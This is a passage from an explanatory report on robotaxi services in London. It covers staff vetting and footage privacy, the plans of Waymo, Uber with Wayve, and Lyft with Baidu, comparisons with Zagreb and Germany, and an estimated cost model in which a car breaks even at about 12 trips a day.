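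About 90% of respondents to the government's consultation wanted safety drivers and passenger assistants to face the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers. The government says it is looking for ways to vet staff who deal with customers and work "in the same space as passengers". That wording leaves out remote staff, even those who can see footage from inside the car from another country, so the checks should cover them as well.

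Operators assured the committee that they would follow data protection law, make data anonymous where possible and delete it soon. Deleting footage quickly protects privacy, but it could destroy evidence of an assault if the passenger takes a few weeks to report it. One solution is to keep the footage locked and open it only when a passenger or the police give a reason, or after a safety alert.

The cars' outside cameras record people who never chose to use the service. Waymo says it uses what its London test cars record "solely" to develop and validate its technology. American police have put such footage to other uses, as when Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo in April 2025 while looking for a hit-and-run driver. Footage from a fleet that films London's streets all day could also help the police with more contentious tasks, such as tracing someone's movements or identifying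 people at a protest. Before the service opens, Londoners need to know when Waymo will hand over footage and whether the police must get a court order first.

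## Who else wants the London market, and could a service pay?

Waymo's rivals for driverless taxis in London are Uber with Wayve and Lyft with Baidu. Uber and Wayve have sold self-driving rides since 3 September, with a licensed driver at the wheel of every car. On rough assumptions, a driverless taxi in London could cover its running costs with about 12 trips a day. A small pilot would still earn very little compared with what Waymo's owner is spending.

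### Uber and Wayve

TfL licensed Wayve's cars as private hire vehicles in early August, on condition that a qualified driver is present and responsible for the car. The approval covers up to 15 cars for a year (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). Uber and its drivers already had private hire licences, so only the cars still needed licensing.

The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with small radar units, and camera pods on the roof and mirrors. Anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may be offered one at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. Passengers can unlock the doors from the app and follow the car's planned path on a screen that works in 64 languages. At launch, passengers could travel anywhere in London except the airports, according to Wayve (2026).

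Reports differ on how many cars there were. Kersley counted 12, while CBS News said Uber had rolled out 15, the most TfL allows. Either way, few Londoners will get a ride soon. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that more than 140,000 had changed a setting in the app to improve their chances. If 12 cars each made 18 trips a day, as Waymo's American cars do, giving each of those people one ride would take about 21 months.

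Olivia Solon of Bloomberg, who rode in one of Wayve's cars on a wet morning, wrote that the driver's hands still hovered over the steering wheel, Popa reported. On a demonstration ride near Big Ben two days before the launch, the driver briefly took control at a junction, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. One ride is not enough to show how often Wayve's drivers have to intervene. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks.

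This can fairly be called London's first self-driving taxi service, because software does the driving and the public pays for the rides, but it isn't driverless, because someone is always in the driver's seat. A self-driving bus, also with a safety driver, carried paying passengers between Fife and Edinburgh from 2023 until early 2025, when the operator withdrew it because too few people used it. Wayve overlooked that service when it said autonomous trips had become available in the United Kingdom for the first time.

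Uber and Wayve plan to add cars gradually, but no expansion had been reported by early December. They would need TfL's agreement to run more than 15 cars, and they have set no date for removing the drivers. Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's self-driving business, said the approval process was "still playing out", according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

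Uber doesn't depend on Wayve alone. It says it has more than 30 self-driving partners across passenger transport, delivery and freight, and expects to offer self-driving trips in up to 15 cities by the end of 2026. That target includes services with a person at the wheel, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's list of cities with driverless service.

### Lyft and Baidu

Baidu began testing self-driving cars in Brent, north-west London, on 28 July, with safety staff on board. Baidu and its partner Freenow, the taxi app owned by Lyft, hope to carry public passengers in 2027, subject to approval, according to Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*.

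Lyft and Baidu showed Baidu's RT6, a car designed as a robotaxi, at an event in London on 22 October. Lyft will run the service and match passengers with cars, while Baidu will supply the vehicles and technical support. The companies want to remove the staff from the cars during 2027 but haven't confirmed a launch date, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026).

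Baidu has more experience of driverless taxis than Wayve. Its Apollo Go service runs commercially in several Chinese cities, including Wuhan, and in Dubai. Baidu may also supply Uber in London, since the headline of TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) names Uber and Lyft as partners in the tests.

| | Waymo | Uber and Wayve | Lyft and Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Jaguar I-Pace | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Baidu RT6 |
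| Software | Waymo | Wayve | Baidu |
| App | Waymo | Uber | Freenow |
| Latest known stage | Tests with safety drivers | Paid rides with licensed drivers | Tests with safety drivers |
| Legal route now | Testing code of practice | Private hire licences | Testing code of practice |
| Needed for a driverless service | APS permit and TfL's consent | APS permit and TfL's consent | APS permit and TfL's consent |

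Uber's head start is therefore limited. Its cars carry paying passengers, unlike Waymo's, but all three groups still need the same permit to run cars without a driver. Waymo could also have offered rides with licensed private hire drivers, but it would have had to build a London taxi business with drivers it intended to remove.

### Is London behind the rest of Europe?

Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, is ahead of London. Verne, a Croatian company, opened a commercial service there in April using software from the Chinese company Pony.ai. Verne's chief executive called it Europe's first real commercial robotaxi service, though the cars had trained operators on board (Tech.eu, *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb*, 2026). Uber added the cars to its app in August, still with a safety operator (Popa, *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb*,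 2026).

On 10 September, Verne and Pony.ai said they had begun carrying passengers in Zagreb with nobody at the wheel. The first route runs 22 km between Verne's headquarters and the city's airport (Sia, 2026, *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb*). The companies called the rides trials, and only invited passengers could take them, according to the Slovenian report *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (Avto-magazin, 2026).

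So Zagreb had paid rides with an operator and driverless rides by invitation, but not a driverless service that anyone could pay to use. This fits the London Assembly's statement in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched in Europe. London could still be the first to get such a service, although Verne has less left to do.

EU-wide approval for driverless cars covers no more than 1,500 a year, according to Popa (2026) in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*. That limit, which doesn't apply in London, leaves plenty of room for a trial in Zagreb but could slow larger plans, such as Pony.ai and Uber's plan to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities. The companies have given no timetable for reaching that number.

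Waymo also plans to enter the EU. On 25 August it announced that it would launch in Germany and planned to start within weeks by mapping one city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In London, Waymo took about four months to go from driving by hand to letting the software drive. At that pace, its software would start driving in Germany early in 2027. Waymo hopes to carry its first public passengers in Tokyo that same year.

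London is therefore no longer Waymo's only way into Europe. If TfL's guidance took another year, the company could move people and cars to Germany, though it has already spent money on service centres and about 100 cars in London.

### What a robotaxi costs to run

Waymo doesn't publish its cost per mile, so any estimate for London involves guesswork. The one below assumes that each car makes 18 trips and drives 150 miles a day, close to Waymo's American averages, with half of those miles empty.

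| Cost | Per car per day | Per mile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | £66 | 44p | Guess: £120,000 spread over five years |
| Depot and cleaning | £36 | 24p | Guess: an hour's work at £20, plus £16 for space |
| Remote staff | £11 | 7p | Waymo's ratio of 70 staff on duty to 3,000 cars, with a guess of £20 an hour |
| Insurance | £12 | 8p | Guess |
| Charging | £18 | 12p | Guess: half a kilowatt-hour per mile at 24p |
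| Tyres and repairs | £15 | 10p | Guess |
| **Total** | **£158** | **£1.05** | |

The car is the largest cost and one of the hardest to estimate. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2021 that a Jaguar with all its equipment cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. That suggests a price above £100,000. The estimate excludes interest, which could add about £10 a day, and assumes the car is worth nothing after five years.

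It also leaves out the costs of developing the software, mapping London and running a head office. These costs don't depend much on how many trips a car makes, so a company has to spread them over as large a fleet as it can.

### What passengers would pay

Waymo has usually charged more than Uber in the United States, but the gap has narrowed. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that Waymo's average price in the San Francisco area in spring 2025 was $20.43, 31% more than Uber's $15.58. By the end of that year, Waymo charged $19.69, 13% more than Uber's $17.47. Many Americans also tip human drivers, which makes the real gap smaller.

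These prices come from one part of the country, where robotaxis are familiar and some people will pay extra for one. Waymo has promised "competitive" but "premium" fares in London, which suggests it hopes to charge extra there too. Uber and Wayve have made that harder by charging no more for a self-driving car.

Waymo's average fare in San Francisco is about £15. If it charged that in London, £2.50 would go to the government in VAT, because Britain exempts bus and train fares from the tax but not rides in small cars. Waymo would keep £12.50 a trip, or £225 a day per car from 18 trips. After daily costs of £158, each car would have £67 a day left, or roughly £24,500 a year, to cover everything the estimate leaves out.

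The profit depends heavily on the fare. At 18 trips a day, the car would stop covering its costs if the average fare fell to about £10.50.

### Why trips per day matter so much

About £125 of the £158 is due whether or not anyone rides in the car. Charging, tyres and repairs come to only about £1.83 a trip, including the empty miles. The daily result is therefore:

profit = trips × (£12.50 − £1.83) − £125

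| Trips per car per day | Income after VAT | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | £100 | £140 | £40 loss |
| 12 | £150 | £147 | £3 profit |
| 18 | £225 | £158 | £67 profit |
| 24 | £300 | £169 | £131 profit |

On these figures a car breaks even at about 12 trips a day. If it enters central London during charging hours, the £13.50 congestion charge raises that to 13.

Eighteen trips may be too many to expect in the centre. At 8 mph, a typical daytime speed there, a car would need almost 19 hours to drive 150 miles. Central trips could be shorter, but passengers would pay less for them. Roads are faster in the outer boroughs, but customers are more spread out, so cars would probably drive further between bookings.

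Uber has an advantage because demand for taxis rises and falls during the day. A company with only robotaxis must either own enough for Friday night, leaving many idle on Tuesday morning, or turn customers away when it is busy. Uber can keep a small robotaxi fleet working nearly all the time and send human drivers to the remaining bookings. Waymo gets some of that benefit in Austin and Atlanta, where it works with Uber, but it won't in London.

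Baidu may have an even bigger advantage in the price of its cars. When it presented the RT6 in 2022, it expected the car to cost 250,000 yuan, then about £30,000. At that price, with other costs unchanged, a car would break even at about seven trips a day. A car in London would need more trips than that, because Baidu has to ship the cars and adapt them for British roads, and the price was a target for production in China. Waymo also expects its newer hardware to cost less, but its London cars are the older Jaguars.

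### What a safety driver does to the sums

A safety driver working 12 hours a day at £20 an hour, including the employer's costs, would add £240 to the car's daily costs. If the car still made 18 trips, its total costs would rise to £398, and it would lose £173 a day instead of making £67.

The car couldn't realistically make enough trips to break even. It would need 34 in those 12 hours, or nearly three an hour, with an empty drive before most of them. It would still lose money if the driver were paid the minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, which would add about £153 in costs.

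Uber and Wayve already have a version of this problem, because they charge ordinary fares for a ride in an expensive car that also has a driver. They probably lose money on each trip. Neither company could afford to run thousands of cars this way, but with 12 or 15 the losses are small, and the companies are learning how the cars perform with real passengers.

Removing the driver saves less than the driver's whole pay, however, because ordinary Uber drivers provide their own cars and pay for insurance and energy. Oxford researchers found that British Uber drivers earned £19 an hour before costs. At that rate, a driver who made 12 trips in an eight-hour shift would take 12 hours to make 18 trips and would earn £228. The robotaxi's £158 is £70 less, or about £4 a trip. Uber would have to pay Wayve for its software out of that £4, while Waymo would have to recover what it spent developing its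 own.

### Who can afford to wait

Waymo can run at a loss for longer than most taxi companies. It raised $16 billion in February, and the Alphabet division it belongs to lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. If all of that loss was Waymo's and losses continued at the same rate, the $16 billion would last about two years.

Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's results separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss comes from robotaxis, or how much of Waymo's share goes on expansion rather than on running today's service. A company can lose billions overall while making money in its older cities, if it is opening new ones quickly enough. The accounts don't show whether Waymo makes money yet in Phoenix or San Francisco.

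A London pilot would make almost no difference to those accounts. Forty cars, each making 18 trips a day, would contribute just under £1 million a year before the cost of engineers, maps and a local office. Waymo would run a pilot for the chance to expand later, so TfL's view on fleet size also matters commercially.

Even a large London service would cover only part of the division's current losses. At £24,500 a car, Waymo would need about 250,000 robotaxis to cover them in full, more than two and a half times the number of private hire vehicles licensed in London.
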